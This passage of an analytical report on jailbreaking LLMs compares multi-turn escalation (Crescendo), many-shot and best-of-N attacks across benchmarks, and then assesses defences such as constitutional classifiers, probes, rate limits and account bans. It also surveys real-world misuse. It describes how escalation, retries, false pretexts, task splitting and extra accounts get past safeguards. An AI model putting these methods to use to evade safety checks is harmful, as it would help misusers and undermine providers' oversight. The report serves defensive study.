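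Chen and colleagues saw models drift internally towards treating a harmful question as harmless during many-shot prompts. The same drift may happen during a Crescendo conversation, although the earlier messages in that conversation really are mostly harmless.

#### Putting the conversation into one prompt

Multi-turn jailbreaks can work even when all the user's messages are sent at once. In *One-Shot is Enough*, Ha, Kim and colleagues (2025) took 537 conversations in which professional testers had jailbroken a model and combined the user's messages from each into a single prompt, leaving out the model's replies. On four models, including GPT-4o and Llama 3 70B, these prompts had attack success rates of 70.6% to 95.9%, up to 17.5 percentage points higher than the original conversations.

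The original conversations were at a disadvantage because the human testers had written their messages for other models and couldn't adapt them to the new replies. The collection also includes many tactics besides gradual escalation. One of the scores Ha and colleagues report uses the most harmful result from three versions of each prompt, so the single prompts get three tries while the conversation gets one.

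Even so, escalation doesn't seem to require separate turns. Models may still be following their own earlier text, because a model given several questions in one prompt normally answers them in order. It has already written the other answers when it reaches the last question.

### Escalation or extra tries

A five-turn conversation gives an attacker five chances to get a harmful answer, and backtracking or starting over adds more. *AutoAdv* (2025) reports that its automated attack succeeded 86% of the time over five turns but only 35% of the time with a single turn. The paper credits the attack's gradual, adaptive approach, but the extra tries could explain much of the gap. Five independent tries with a 35% chance each would succeed at least once 88% of the time. Five plain retries would probably do somewhat worse than that, because real requests vary in difficulty.

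Ten many-shot prompts succeeded more often than one Crescendo run that used a similar number of messages, even though many-shot prompting is the weaker attack. On GPT-4, the average Crescendo run succeeded 56% of the time and used around ten messages at most, or perhaps twenty if backtracked messages don't count as rounds. Ten separate many-shot prompts succeeded on 86% of the same requests. On Gemini Pro, the figures were 83% for Crescendo and 88% for many-shot. The many-shot prompts were much longer, however, and therefore more expensive.

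This supports the sceptical view that a multi-turn attack is mostly a convenient way to sample many prompts. But the Llama 2 experiment, where an innocent opening question raised the chance of compliance from 36% to nearly 100%, is hard to explain that way.

Russinovich and colleagues tested the effect of retries more directly by allowing zero, five or ten backtracks on GPT-4. Without backtracking, one political misinformation task still succeeded every time, but getting the model to write an extremist manifesto was difficult. Doubling the number of rounds only partly made up for the missing backtracks. Retries therefore seem to matter most for requests that the model resists strongly, which are presumably the ones a developer cares about most.

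#### Separating the parts of the attack

*MT-JailBench* (Zhang, Wei and colleagues, 2026) compared five multi-turn attacks on HarmBench's 159 plain requests under the same rules. With the large budget, each attack kept its original design and could exchange up to 50 messages with the target. The small budget allowed ten exchanges, with at most three retries per turn and no restarts. The researchers also checked how many successes remained when three different judges had to agree.

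| Attack on GPT-4o | Large budget | Small budget | Small budget, three judges agree |
|---|---|---|---|
| Crescendo | 74.2% | 79.3% | 67.3% |
| X-Teaming | 87.9% | 71.7% | 59.8% |
| Chain of Attack | 92.5% | 80.5% | 44.7% |
| ActorBreaker | 64.8% | 30.8% | 19.5% |
| Foot-In-The-Door | 86.8% | 79.3% | 17.6% |

Crescendo had the second-lowest success rate under the original rules and the highest under the strictest ones. With fewer tries, its success rate changed by −3 to +5 points across four models, while ActorBreaker's fell by up to 36. Crescendo's rate rose on GPT-4o, but fewer tries can't really have helped it, so a difference of a few points is probably chance.

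The result is good evidence that Crescendo doesn't depend on a huge search, but the small budget restricted it less than some of the other attacks. Crescendo's original design uses ten rounds, while X-Teaming can restart with a new strategy and ActorBreaker can switch to a new approach. Even the small budget allows three retries per turn, so this test doesn't show how well Crescendo would work without retries.

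To see which parts mattered, Zhang, Wei and colleagues replaced Crescendo's components one at a time with those of other attacks. Changing how the program wrote its messages reduced success the most. Changing the rules for rewording a refused message and for deciding when to retry or start over had a smaller effect. Crescendo and X-Teaming, the two strongest attacks under strict judging, both write each message in response to the conversation so far. Attacks that plan their messages in advance did worse.

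Starting over still helped in a separate test that allowed several full runs, where the success rate with Crescendo's message writer rose quickly over the first few. Good messages and well-chosen retries seem to work best together. When the researchers combined that writer with X-Teaming's rules for rewording and retrying, the new attack beat both originals on 19 of 21 models, and it beat Crescendo by more than 20 points on several.

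The Foot-In-The-Door attack is built around the same effect, so it is a useful check on the psychological comparison. Its success rate on GPT-4o dropped from 87% to 18% under the strictest rules, almost entirely because the other judges rejected responses that had been counted as successes, so small steps alone evidently don't make an attack strong.

Newer models were also more resistant. Under the strictest rules, Crescendo's success rate was 67% on GPT-4o but 18% on GPT-5. The most successful attack on GPT-5 was X-Teaming, at 25%.

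#### Fixed conversations with one try

Another approach is to give single prompts and conversations one try each. *MultiBreak* (Song, Liu and colleagues, 2026) did this with 10,389 conversations of two to six turns, scripted in advance so that they didn't adapt to the model's replies. Conversations succeeded more often than single prompts for the same harmful goals, and the gap grew with the number of turns. In one category of harm, six-turn conversations had a success rate 44.8 points higher than single prompts.

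This result doesn't establish that multiple turns help without retries, because Song and colleagues had already done the retries while building the set. They tried out their scripts on five models, kept those that worked well and rewrote some of the borderline ones. The single prompts came from ADV-LLM and didn't go through the same selection. The 44.8-point gap also comes from the categories where single prompts had done worst, and some of those low scores may have been due to chance.

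Repeating the scripted conversations also raised their success rate. On GPT-4.1-mini, it rose from 80% after one try to 93% after ten, according to one judge. The judges' results differed much more on some other models. On a small DeepSeek model, Llama Guard classified 83% of first tries as successes and GPT-4o-mini classified 27%. In a human check of replies from that model, people's labels matched Llama Guard's 77% of the time and the GPT judge's only 13% of the time. But Llama Guard also flagged 60% of the replies that people considered harmless, so neither success rate is reliable.

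None of these experiments matches conversations and single prompts on all three of requests, writing quality and number of messages. I think escalation has a real effect, since the order and wording of a conversation can change a single reply so much. But in published comparisons, the gains attributed to escalation often come partly from making more attempts, and on hard requests an attacker probably needs both escalation and repeated attempts.

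### Cisco's test of newer models

The broadest recent test comes from Cisco, a networking company that also sells AI security products. In *Proprietary Problems*, Conley and Chang (2026) tested 15 closed models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Amazon and xAI, using 2,006 single prompts on each model and 6,986 multi-turn attacks in total. These covered many kinds of harm and used five main strategies: role-play, misdirection, reframing a refused request, splitting a request into pieces, and gradual escalation.

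| Model | Single-turn success | Multi-turn success |
|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.1 Fast, without reasoning | 34.2% | 88.3% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 18.1% | 73.4% |
| Grok 4.1 Fast, with reasoning | 24.0% | 43.5% |
| Nova Micro | 64.9% | 30.9% |
| Nova Lite | 63.6% | 28.9% |
| GPT-5.4 | 2.7% | 24.7% |
| GPT-5.2 | 4.7% | 23.5% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 2.2% | 11.2% |
| Nova 2 Lite | 34.1% | 7.9% |

Some multi-turn attacks succeeded against every model, including those that almost always refused single prompts. Attack success rates for the five Claude models were 2% to 4% with single prompts and 11% to 16% over multiple turns. Cisco found a similar pattern in an earlier study of eight open models, where multi-turn attacks succeeded two to ten times as often as single prompts.

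Amazon's three Nova models resisted multi-turn attacks better than single-prompt attacks. Extra turns can't explain this, because an attacker with several messages could always open with the best single prompt. The two tests must have used different requests or techniques, so the gap between the single-turn and multi-turn scores doesn't measure the effect of adding turns. The gap still supports Conley and Chang's point that a good single-turn score doesn't reliably predict how a model handles a conversation.

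The two Grok rows are a cleaner comparison because they show the same model under the same test. Turning on reasoning cut multi-turn success by 45 points and single-turn success by 10.

The researchers chose prompts they expected to be difficult, so the rates aren't estimates of how often ordinary misuse succeeds. They also tested the models without the system prompts and content filters that a finished product might add. The report takes its success labels from Cisco's existing testing process and gives no error rate for them. The multi-turn rates count individual attacks, and conversations averaged nearly five attacks each, so the chance of at least one success in a conversation was presumably higher.

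Press coverage in July made the findings sound more specific. Citing the Wall Street Journal, *No AI model is fully resistant to bioweapon queries, Cisco found* (Constantin, 2026) reported that Cisco had bypassed the safeguards of ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini within five turns to get information about biological weapons. The headline also gives success rates of up to 88%. That figure matches the overall rate for Grok 4.1 Fast in Cisco's May report, which combined many subjects and stated no five-turn limit, so it shouldn't be read as the success rate for questions about biological weapons.

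Gradual escalation was the least successful of Cisco's five strategies, at 20%, while role-play was the most successful, at 30%. Crescendo did best under strict rules in *MT-JailBench*, but the two tests measured different things. Cisco compared broad strategies across 15 models, while *MT-JailBench* compared complete programs and found that the writing of the messages mattered most. A program with well-written escalating messages could easily beat a role-play attack with poorly written ones, even if role-play works better on average.

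## What defences do against repeated and gradual attempts

Besides training a chatbot to refuse, the company that runs it can screen messages, keep records of what each account sends, and close accounts. An attacker's overall chance of success depends on how likely a single attempt is to succeed, whether each retry is a new chance, and how many retries the company allows. A defence can change any of these.

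Anthropic's standard for models that might help someone build a weapon of mass destruction requires safeguards that are "robust to persistent attempts to misuse" the model, so blocking most first attempts isn't enough.

### Lowering the chance that one attempt succeeds

Safety training alone leaves a gap that a patient attacker could use. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 reports a test of openly harmful requests in seven languages, with the external safeguards switched off. Through the API, without a system prompt, 5.33% of the model's responses were harmful. On Claude.ai, safety instructions in the system prompt cut that rate to 0.47%. But API customers write their own system prompts, so an attacker can leave those instructions out.

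Anthropic grades this test strictly, so many of the failures were mild. The model often refused the explicit request but then added related practical detail. Newer models don't always do better. Claude Mythos 5, an earlier model, gave harmless responses 97.09% of the time on the same API test.

Screening classifiers catch some of what training misses. For the system in *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), Anthropic wrote rules about which content to allow and used them to generate training examples for two classifiers. One reads the user's message, and the other reads the reply as the model writes it and can stop it partway. Screening the reply makes sense against attacks that rely on quantity, because the answer to even a badly scrambled question about bread is usually a readable recipe. *Constitutional Classifiers* reports that the reply classifier mitigates many-shot jailbreaking and GCG.

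According to Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers*, the first version of the classifiers cut the jailbreak success rate from 86% to 4.4%. It also raised computing costs by 23.7% and refusals of harmless requests by 0.38 percentage points.

#### The second generation

The original system read each message and each reply separately, and attackers learned to make both look harmless on their own. In *Constitutional Classifiers++*, Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) therefore tested an exchange classifier, which reads the reply together with the conversation that led to it. This should also help against Crescendo, where a message like "tell me more about that" means little without the earlier turns. But their testers could use any method, so the results don't show how well the classifier works against gradual attacks in particular.

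The exchange classifier took a lot of compute to run, so the researchers put a lighter check in front of it. The final version uses a probe, which is a simple calculation on the numbers the model produces internally as it writes. For a typical open model, a probe needs about 377,000 operations per token, while even a small separate model needs around 8 billion. The probe checks all traffic and sends about 5.5% of it to the full classifier, and the system then combines the two scores.

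The researchers trained the probe to rate a harmless opening as harmless even when the exchange later turns harmful. The probe averages its score over several tokens, so a single alarming word doesn't stop a reply.

| System | Computing cost, relative to the older design | Share of real traffic refused | Serious jailbreaks found |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate input and output classifiers | 100% | 0.073% | 13 in 695,000 attempts |
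| Exchange classifier | 150% | 0.038% | 2 in 226,000 attempts |
| Small classifier, then a larger one | 27.8% | 0.036% | 5 in 569,000 attempts |
| Probe, then probe and classifier together | 3.5% | 0.050% | 1 in 198,000 attempts |

A jailbreak counted as serious if it got the model to answer more than five of eight dangerous questions, each in at least half the detail an unprotected model would give. Testers spent about 1,700 hours on the final system, and none found a jailbreak that got it to answer all eight.

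The fall in cost is large and convincing, but the evidence for better protection is weaker because testers found so few serious jailbreaks. If the final system were no safer than the oldest one, we'd expect 3.7 serious jailbreaks in 198,000 attempts, with about a 12% chance of finding one or none. The systems also guarded different Claude models, and the questions and prizes changed over time. Expert testers outside the prize programme found universal jailbreaks for the third system in the table, though they needed automated tools and a lot of effort.

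Most of the reported drop in wrongful refusals seems to have come from something other than the new architecture. Anthropic reports an 87% drop, from 0.38% to 0.05%, but when Cunningham and colleagues rebuilt the older design for their comparison, it refused only 0.073% of traffic.

Adding a second check lowers p most when the two checks make different mistakes. If safety training fails on 5% of attempts and a classifier misses 5% of those failures, p falls to 0.25%. If the classifier tends to miss the same strange requests that get past the model's safety training, p falls by less. Cunningham and colleagues compared their classifiers on about 7,000 recorded jailbreak attempts. The probe and a separate classifier gave less similar scores than two separate classifiers did, and combining the probe with a classifier stopped more attacks than combining two classifiers.

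#### Who pays for a wider safety margin

Anthropic accepted many more wrongful blocks when it released Claude Fable 5 in June 2026. *Redeploying Fable 5* (Anthropic, 2026) explains that the company's classifiers have a "safety margin", so they also block requests that are probably harmless but close to a forbidden subject. Anthropic made this margin much larger than in any earlier launch.

Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) says that the safety margin at launch covered almost all biology questions, which went to a less capable model instead of Fable 5. By August, retraining had cut these fallbacks by about 85%. Questions about virology, toxicology and molecular design still went to the less capable model, so Fable 5 wasn't yet usable for professional biology research.

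This kind of problem is hard to see in average figures. Interconnects' *Claude Fable 5 and new AI safety fables* quotes Anthropic's early estimate that more than 95% of sessions involved no fallback. A virologist may still run into the classifiers every day, even if someone who uses the model to plan meals never notices them.

### When a retry gives the attacker a new chance

Two classifiers that each block 99% of attempts on average can differ greatly in how well they stop someone who tries a hundred times. Suppose every attempt would succeed without a classifier. The first classifier misses each attempt with an independent 1% chance, so an attacker who tries a hundred times gets through at least once in 63% of cases. The second always blocks 99 requests out of 100 and never blocks the other one, so an attacker who tries a randomly chosen request a hundred times succeeds in only 1% of cases.

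In June 2026, Amazon researchers found a way past some of Fable 5's cybersecurity safeguards, and Anthropic trained a new classifier that blocks the technique in over 99% of cases. We don't know whether the remaining cases are particular requests or chance failures, so we can't tell how much a persistent attacker would gain. Anthropic says that what gets through isn't detailed enough to help with a cyberattack, which may matter more than the percentage.

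Resending the same prompt doesn't help an attacker if the classifier always gives that prompt the same verdict. It might help if the classifier reads replies instead, because the model may write a new reply each time, and one of them might get through.

Best-of-N sampling varies the prompt, which gets around defences that always give the same verdict on the same prompt. Zhang and colleagues found that a classifier-based defence on Llama 3.1 8B failed on 13 of 100 requests when the attacker kept sending the same prompt and on 57 when the prompt varied. The classifier was just as consistent in both tests, but each new version of the prompt gave it another chance to make a mistake.

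Zhang and colleagues found that standardising characters, capital letters and spaces before screening didn't make any of the altered versions that best-of-N produces identical again. Lower-casing a word, for example, doesn't put its scrambled letters back in order. A defender would need to recover what the message means, which is much harder and could introduce new mistakes.

#### Keeping screening separate from answering

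Some defences can reach a different verdict when the same prompt is sent again. In SAGE, the model assesses the request and answers it in a single randomly sampled reply, so an attacker who is refused can simply retry.

Zhang and colleagues compared SAGE on Gemma 2 9B with Llama Guard, a separate classifier, using 100 attempts at each of 100 requests. SAGE stopped 99.8% of attempts and Llama Guard stopped 95.6%. However, the about 20 attempts that got past SAGE led to harmful answers on 12 requests, while the about 440 that got past Llama Guard did so on only 10.

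A difference of two requests is too small to show that Llama Guard was better. Still, a defence can fail more than twenty times as often per attempt as another and do no worse against a persistent attacker.

Zhang and colleagues also turned off the randomness in the answering model and measured how far the share of requests lost fell, as a percentage of its starting level. On four open models, this percentage was 29 to 82 points higher under SAGE than with no defence. For a defence that used a separate model with fixed settings, the difference ranged from −5 to 25 points. These results fit the idea that attackers were resampling the verdict, though the researchers do not say that resampling was the cause.

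They recommend screening with a separate, deterministic model. This seems sensible, but it adds delay and computation and may lead to more wrongful refusals. They measured none of these effects. The separate classifier can also be inaccurate, and an attacker who finds a consistent mistake can reuse it. If a wording about bread gets through, it will keep working until someone fixes the classifier.

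### Limiting the number of attempts

A company that can't make each attempt unlikely enough to succeed can try to limit the number of attempts. A rate limit, which caps how many messages an account can send in a set period, only slows an attacker down. At 100 messages a day, 10,000 attempts take 100 days. Closing the attacker's account does more, because it stops the attempts.

Suppose a provider flags half of an attacker's attempts and closes the account after five flags. The attacker gets about ten tries. If each try has a 1% chance of success, the chance that at least one works is

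1 − 0.99^10 ≈ 10%.

Over 100 tries, it would have been 63%.

The number of tries varies with luck, and a slightly longer calculation takes this into account. Let f be the chance that the provider flags an attempt, k the number of flags that close the account, and p the chance that an attempt succeeds without a flag. Attempts that do neither change nothing, so we can ignore them. Of those that remain, a share f / (f + p) are flags, and the attacker fails if the first k of them are all flags:

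chance of success per account = 1 − (f / (f + p))^k ≈ k · p / f.

The approximation works when p is much smaller than f. With k = 5, the full formula gives:

| Share of attempts flagged | Average tries before a ban | Chance of success if p = 1% | Chance of success if p = 0.1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 100 | 60% | 9% |
| 10% | 50 | 38% | 5% |
| 50% | 10 | 9% | 1% |
| 95% | about 5 | 5% | 0.5% |

Raising the flag rate from 5% to 50% greatly reduces the number of attempts an attacker can make before being banned, while raising it from 50% to 95% only halves the number that remain. A detector that misses half of all attempts can therefore still be a good basis for bans, even though it would be a bad filter.

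Real thresholds for banning accounts must also allow for harmless users who are flagged by mistake. Suppose a classifier wrongly flags 0.05% of harmless messages, which is the share of all traffic that Anthropic's newest system refused. Someone who sends 1,500 messages a month would then have about a 0.1% chance of collecting five flags in that month, if the mistakes are independent. If five flags led to a ban, roughly 1,000 of every million such users would be wrongly banned each month. In practice, the mistakes wouldn't be independent, because they would fall mostly on people whose work sounds dangerous. A company would probably need someone to review cases before closing accounts.

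#### More accounts

The simplest way around a ban is to use another account. In the example above, one account gives the attacker a 9% chance of success, seven give about 50%, and ten give 63%. An attacker would need about eleven accounts on average to succeed once.

The defence then depends on how much an account costs and whether the provider can link one account to another. An account that requires only an email address may cost almost nothing. A provider that checks phone numbers or payment details can raise the price, and it can also look for the same strange request coming from many accounts. Best-of-N sampling is fairly easy to detect this way because it sends hundreds of garbled versions of one question.

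Limits on volume do less against the other attacks in this report. A many-shot prompt is a single message, so a provider has to rely on screening or changing the prompt. Crescendo often succeeds within ten turns, most of which look like ordinary conversation, so it may finish before it triggers many flags.

#### Watching conversations and accounts over time

Backtracking makes gradual attacks harder to monitor, but the provider can keep the refused messages in its records. A monitor that reads only the current version of the conversation might find ten polite questions about medieval food and miss the six refused requests for a bread recipe that appear in the account's full history.

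Counting refusals across the whole account could therefore hinder Crescendo most on requests that models strongly resist, where it depends on retries. A limit of five refusals would probably have ended some of Crescendomation's runs early. Such a limit would also catch people who rephrase an innocent question after a mistaken refusal, so a refusal should probably count for less than a classifier flag.

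Companies do some monitoring of this sort after the fact. Anthropic lists offline monitoring among Fable 5's safeguards, alongside access controls, training and classifiers. Offline monitoring can't take back an answer, but it can lead to a ban or help the company fix a weakness before others use it. It also reduces users' privacy, because people who want to use Fable have to let Anthropic keep their data for 30 days, as Zvi notes in *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*.

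Anthropic also runs an internal cybersecurity test in which an attacking model without safety training gets up to 400 calls to the protected model. The attacker is told when the safeguards block it, and it can return to an earlier point and try again. Anthropic reports that Fable 5.1 resisted about as well as Fable 5. This test simulates a persistent attacker better than one that allows a single try per request, though 400 calls is far fewer than the 10,000 in the original best-of-N study.

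Trajectory Labs, an outside security testing company, spent about 74 hours and over 6,500 requests on Fable 5.1 without finding a universal jailbreak or getting a complete working exploit from the model alone. In four sessions, it did get a complete exploit by also using a second, weaker model. Gray Swan's automated attacker obtained useful information for two of 100 questions whose answers have both harmful and legitimate uses, and for none of 100 harmful questions.

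Anthropic has proposed counting retries when companies rate how serious a jailbreak is. Under its draft scheme, a method that takes skilled prompting and many retries scores lower for ease of use than one that works on the first or second try. I think this makes sense when a person has to retry by hand, but it could underrate best-of-N, where a program sends the retries.

#### Models that anyone can download

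None of these limits apply when an attacker runs the model on their own computer, because nobody counts the attempts and there is no account to close. The UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* notes that people can cheaply remove a downloaded model's trained refusals and switch off any separate classifiers. The developer can't repair a weakness in copies that people already have.

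Someone with the weights therefore has little reason to try 10,000 scrambled prompts. The more promising defence is to remove dangerous material from the training data, so the model never learns it. The UK AI Security Institute has seen early evidence that this can work, but it isn't clear how precisely developers can remove harmful knowledge without losing useful knowledge.

### What investment has bought

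The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests leading models, measures safeguards by how long its experts need to find a universal jailbreak. For two models released six months apart, they needed about ten minutes on the earlier one and over seven hours on the later one, roughly 40 times as long. Davies (2025) presented these figures in *State of Jailbreaks*, a talk dated December 1, 2025. The Trends Report repeated them, and the UK government's *Frontier AI Trends report factsheet* (2025) dates that report to December 18.

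The comparison shows real progress, but it isn't a clean measure of one company's improvement. The UK AI Security Institute doesn't name the models or their developers, and the quality of safeguards varies a lot between companies. Davies says some recent models took about 30 minutes to break and others about five hours. The attacks also differed. The testers broke the earlier model with a public method but had to invent a new one for the later model, so part of the 40-fold gap is the extra time needed to develop an attack.

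Both times were for requests about biological misuse, which companies defend especially heavily. On one model, the testers needed about five hours for biology but only ten minutes for other harmful requests. Some requests needed no jailbreak. A headline about a model's strong safeguards may therefore be true for biological weapons but not for most other subjects.

The improvement seems to come from deliberate spending on defences, since more capable models weren't much harder to break. In data from a public competition, models' scores on a difficult science test explained only about 10% of the variation in their resistance to attack (R² = 0.097). It is encouraging that companies can choose to spend more on defences, but they can't expect the problem to go away as models get smarter.

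The Institute still broke every system it tested, and seven hours of expert time isn't much for a well-funded attacker. A novice would probably take far longer, but once someone publishes a universal jailbreak, others can use it without repeating the work. How useful it is to them then depends on how quickly the company finds and blocks it.

#### Newer figures

Expert testers can still jailbreak newer models within hours or days. According to The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests*, the Institute took six hours to develop a universal jailbreak for GPT-5.5 that worked on every harmful cybersecurity request in the test. OpenAI then updated its safeguards, but a configuration problem prevented the Institute from checking the final version.

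SC Media's *Mythos-level Fable model released to public* reports that, within a few hours, the Institute found a jailbreak for Claude Fable 5 that worked on single questions about software vulnerabilities. After about two days, the testers had extended it to harmful tasks with several steps, but they hadn't completed a full, long attack. The Institute warned that these were interim results from a rushed test and not comparable with its other times. Comparing them with the seven-hour figure therefore can't show whether progress has stopped or sped up.

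*Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* reports that the dollar cost of a universal jailbreak varied more than a hundredfold between models in FAR.AI's tests. The testers found no universal jailbreak for Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol, so the $14,000 estimate for these models is only a lower limit.

The result for GPT-5.6 seems to conflict with the Institute's. Penligent, a security company, reports that according to OpenAI's system card, the Institute found universal cybersecurity jailbreaks in every round of testing before launch, some developed within hours. OpenAI says it blocked those particular attacks before release. The Institute's experts may also have tried things that FAR.AI's testers didn't. Both results could be right, and a buyer who saw only one would be misled.

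Attack methods are improving too. In February 2026, the UK AI Security Institute announced an automated technique that produces universal jailbreaks of the best-defended systems. Davies had already observed that attackers responded to each advance in defence with more sophisticated attacks, and thought that companies were "a long way from cracking it".

The Trends Report makes the more modest case that safeguards give governments and other institutions time to prepare. Building a model with a given ability gets cheaper every year, so a dangerous ability will eventually reach models with weak safeguards or none. Strong defences on the leading models can delay this. Holding models back can also give institutions more time. On November 30, 2026, Anthropic announced that it had paused the general release of new advanced models so that its safety and security measures could keep up (Eadicicco,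 2026, *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*).

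## What people who misuse chatbots are known to do

People who misuse chatbots rarely publish their attempts, so we learn about them from public collections of conversations, cases that companies and police have uncovered, and tests in which people play the attacker.

### Public collections of conversations

People who try to jailbreak a chatbot seem to write much like everyone else. In *Mass-Scale Analysis of In-the-Wild Conversations Reveals Complexity Bounds on LLM Jailbreaking*, Creo, Castro Fernandez and Cebrian (2025) combined six public datasets with a total of 2,224,629 conversations to find out whether jailbreaking takes more elaborate language than normal use.

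| Dataset | Conversations | Where they come from |
|---|---|---|
| LMSYS | 1,000,000 | General public |
| WildChat | 990,372 | General public |
| ShareGPT | 90,665 | Chats that users chose to share |
| GRT2 | 72,050 | AI Village at DEF CON 32, a hacking conference |
| OASST2 | 65,143 | General public |
| GRT1 | 6,399 | AI Village at DEF CON 31 |

Creo and colleagues sorted the conversations by automatic toxicity scores, with a threshold of 0.5. If both the user and the chatbot scored as toxic, they counted the conversation as a successful jailbreak, and if only the user did, as a failed one. They classed the rest as normal. About 5% of the conversations counted as attempts, and about a third of those as successes.

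They then took up to 10,000 conversations of each type from each dataset, leaving 103,981 to analyse. This gave them plenty of jailbreaks to study, but the sample no longer reflects ordinary use. For example, GRT1 makes up 0.3% of the full collection but could make up 6% of the sample.

The researchers compared users' messages on twelve measures, including length, variety of vocabulary, ease of reading and how far a computer could compress the text. With so much data, even trivial differences pass a test of statistical significance, so they looked at the size of each difference instead. They used Cliff's delta:

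δ = P(A > B) − P(A < B).

Here A and B are the values for random messages from two different groups. If the groups are alike, δ is 0. If δ is 0.20 and there are no ties, A is larger than B in 60% of pairs.

Of 36 comparisons, 33 gave a δ between −0.15 and 0.15, which Creo and colleagues treat as negligible. The other three all compared successful jailbreaks with normal conversations. Messages in successful jailbreaks were somewhat longer (δ = 0.20) and scored lower on vocabulary variety (−0.18) and on the compression measure (−0.16). Both scores tend to fall as messages get longer, so all three differences may reflect message length.

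Conversations from the hacking conference and the general public were also much alike. The largest gaps were between the two DEF CON events, where conversation length differed (δ = −0.45). Creo and colleagues take this as further evidence that different kinds of users write in similar ways. It could also mean that an event's setup affects the conversations more than the mix of participants does.

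The finding about wording is convincing, but the researchers also conclude that users are "stuck" at a certain level of complexity, so defenders needn't expect an endless arms race with the general public. Comparisons of whole groups can't establish such a ceiling. If 1% of the successful jailbreaks were far more elaborate than everything else, δ would change by only about 0.01. That 1% would be about 360 conversations in the full collection, and they could be the ones that matter most.

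Creo and colleagues also found that complexity doesn't follow a power law, in which a few messages would be vastly more complex than the rest. They see this as another sign of a limit. But a log-normal distribution has no upper limit either, so ruling out a power law doesn't show that a limit exists.

#### What a toxicity score misses

A toxicity score measures how offensive a text is, which is a poor guide to whether a chatbot has broken its developer's rules. Defining jailbreaks by this score counts a user who insults a chatbot and gets an insult back, but misses one who politely talks it into revealing information it isn't allowed to share. Creo and colleagues ignored users' intentions because intent is hard to measure in real conversations. This is reasonable for a study of this size, but it means their "jailbreaks" include a lot of plain rudeness and leave out the best-disguised attacks.

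The method would probably miss much of what this report describes. Most of the user's messages in a Crescendo conversation look harmless, so the method could easily classify the conversation as normal. It might also miss a best-of-N attack if the scoring program failed to recognise the scrambled words.

Even if the program did recognise them, the complexity of a message doesn't indicate how many times someone sends it. The study treats each conversation separately, so a person who started a new chat for each of 300 retries would look like 300 people who each tried once. Best-of-N doesn't need complicated prose, so a limit on how elaborately people write wouldn't stop a program from sending many messages.

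The conversations are also old, mostly from 2023 and 2024. Crescendo became public in April 2024 and best-of-N sampling in December 2024, so few of these users could have learned either method from the papers. Anyone planning a serious crime also has good reason to avoid a service that might release their messages.

In WildChat, the only dataset that covers a long enough period to show changes over time, the chatbot's replies became less toxic in June 2023 (δ = −0.217), while users' messages stayed about as toxic. Creo and colleagues attribute the change to updates to GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. The improvement lasted, apart from a small rise in toxicity in the final month.

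They also worry that researchers could upset this balance by publishing attacks more sophisticated than anything users would invent. The concern seems fair, since people can use a downloaded program without understanding how it works.

#### Prompts from forums

Forum posts are a different kind of record because they contain the jailbreaks that people thought worth sharing. Shen and colleagues' collection from 2022 and 2023 is now mainly useful as a record of a time when thousands of people could paste the same role-play prompt into ChatGPT.

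Jailbreakers may look so ordinary in the conversation data partly because they copy prompts from others, which doesn't take the skill needed to write them. Pasted prompts would also make messages longer, and the successful messages were longer, but length alone can't show that people were copying.

A forum collection leaves out attempts that people gave up on and methods they kept to themselves. People with a working jailbreak have a reason not to post it, because developers read the forums too. We also can't tell from a post's popularity how many readers used the prompt, how often they had to retry, or whether they wanted anything more harmful than profanity.

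### Misuse that companies and police uncover

AI companies can look for misuse across all their accounts, including private ones. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (September 2026) described operations the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. The people behind them included suspected state-sponsored groups, criminals, spyware vendors, propaganda institutions and politically motivated individuals. One operation was a network of fake dating apps meant to defraud users, and others were surveillance systems meant to identify dissidents.

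CyberScoop, a cybersecurity news site, highlighted a group of Chinese undergraduates who produced exploits (programs that take advantage of software flaws) and an espionage campaign against more than 20 organisations. According to its summary of Anthropic's findings, AI has removed the skill advantage state hackers once had over lone criminals. If so, getting a capable model to cooperate may now matter more than an attacker's hacking ability.

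Some of these operations may have needed little or no jailbreaking. A request for a dating app's sign-up page looks harmless to a chatbot that doesn't know what the app is for. The user can leave the purpose out, invent an innocent one, or split the project into parts that each look ordinary. These methods don't require scrambled text or hundreds of examples, and a filter for dangerous subjects would have little to detect.

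It is hard to say how common false pretexts and split tasks are compared with persistent retrying or automated search. Anthropic states that its cases "aren't typical misuse" and that it chose the most notable and novel ones, so counts of the techniques in them would reflect that selection more than misuse in general. Likewise, the report's page counts, about 40 for influence operations and four for scams and fraud, don't show that scams are ten times rarer.

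Anthropic writes that sophisticated and persistent actors "continuously test our safeguards". This confirms that some real attackers keep trying, but we can't tell from it how many messages they send or whether they automate them.

An Anthropic study of 832 accounts, summarised by the law firm Mishcon de Reya, covers a broader set of cases. About 67% of the accounts, or 560, used AI to write malware. Only 6.5%, or about 54, used it to help move from one computer to another inside a network they had already entered. These figures describe what people wanted from the model, but not how they got it to help.

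Nearly all the cases in Anthropic's September report involved the Haiku, Sonnet and Opus models. The only case involving the more capable Fable or Mythos class was illicit distillation, in which someone trains another model on Claude's answers. Fable's stronger safeguards may not explain why there weren't more, since Anthropic released Fable 5 only in June, near the end of the period the report covers, and attackers may have found the other models good enough.

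#### Misuse that nobody notices

Threat reports can include failures as well as successes. Users in Yemen tried and failed to build missiles with Claude's help, according to ABC News' *AI models used to plan 'viable' attack plots in test despite safeguards* (2026). But the reports can't include successful misuse that the company never detected.

Missing cases also distort estimates of which methods people use. Suppose 1,000 people each send a forbidden question hundreds of times, and another 1,000 each tell the chatbot one believable lie. If the company catches 60% of the first group and 6% of the second, its records will contain 600 people who retried and 60 who lied. Retrying will look ten times as common as lying, even though equal numbers of people did each.

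A technique's absence from threat reports is more informative if the technique is easy to detect. Best-of-N sampling is fairly easy to detect, so if it rarely appeared in the reports, it would probably be rare on the services monitored by the companies that publish them. A lack of believable lies in the reports would mean much less, because those are harder to detect.

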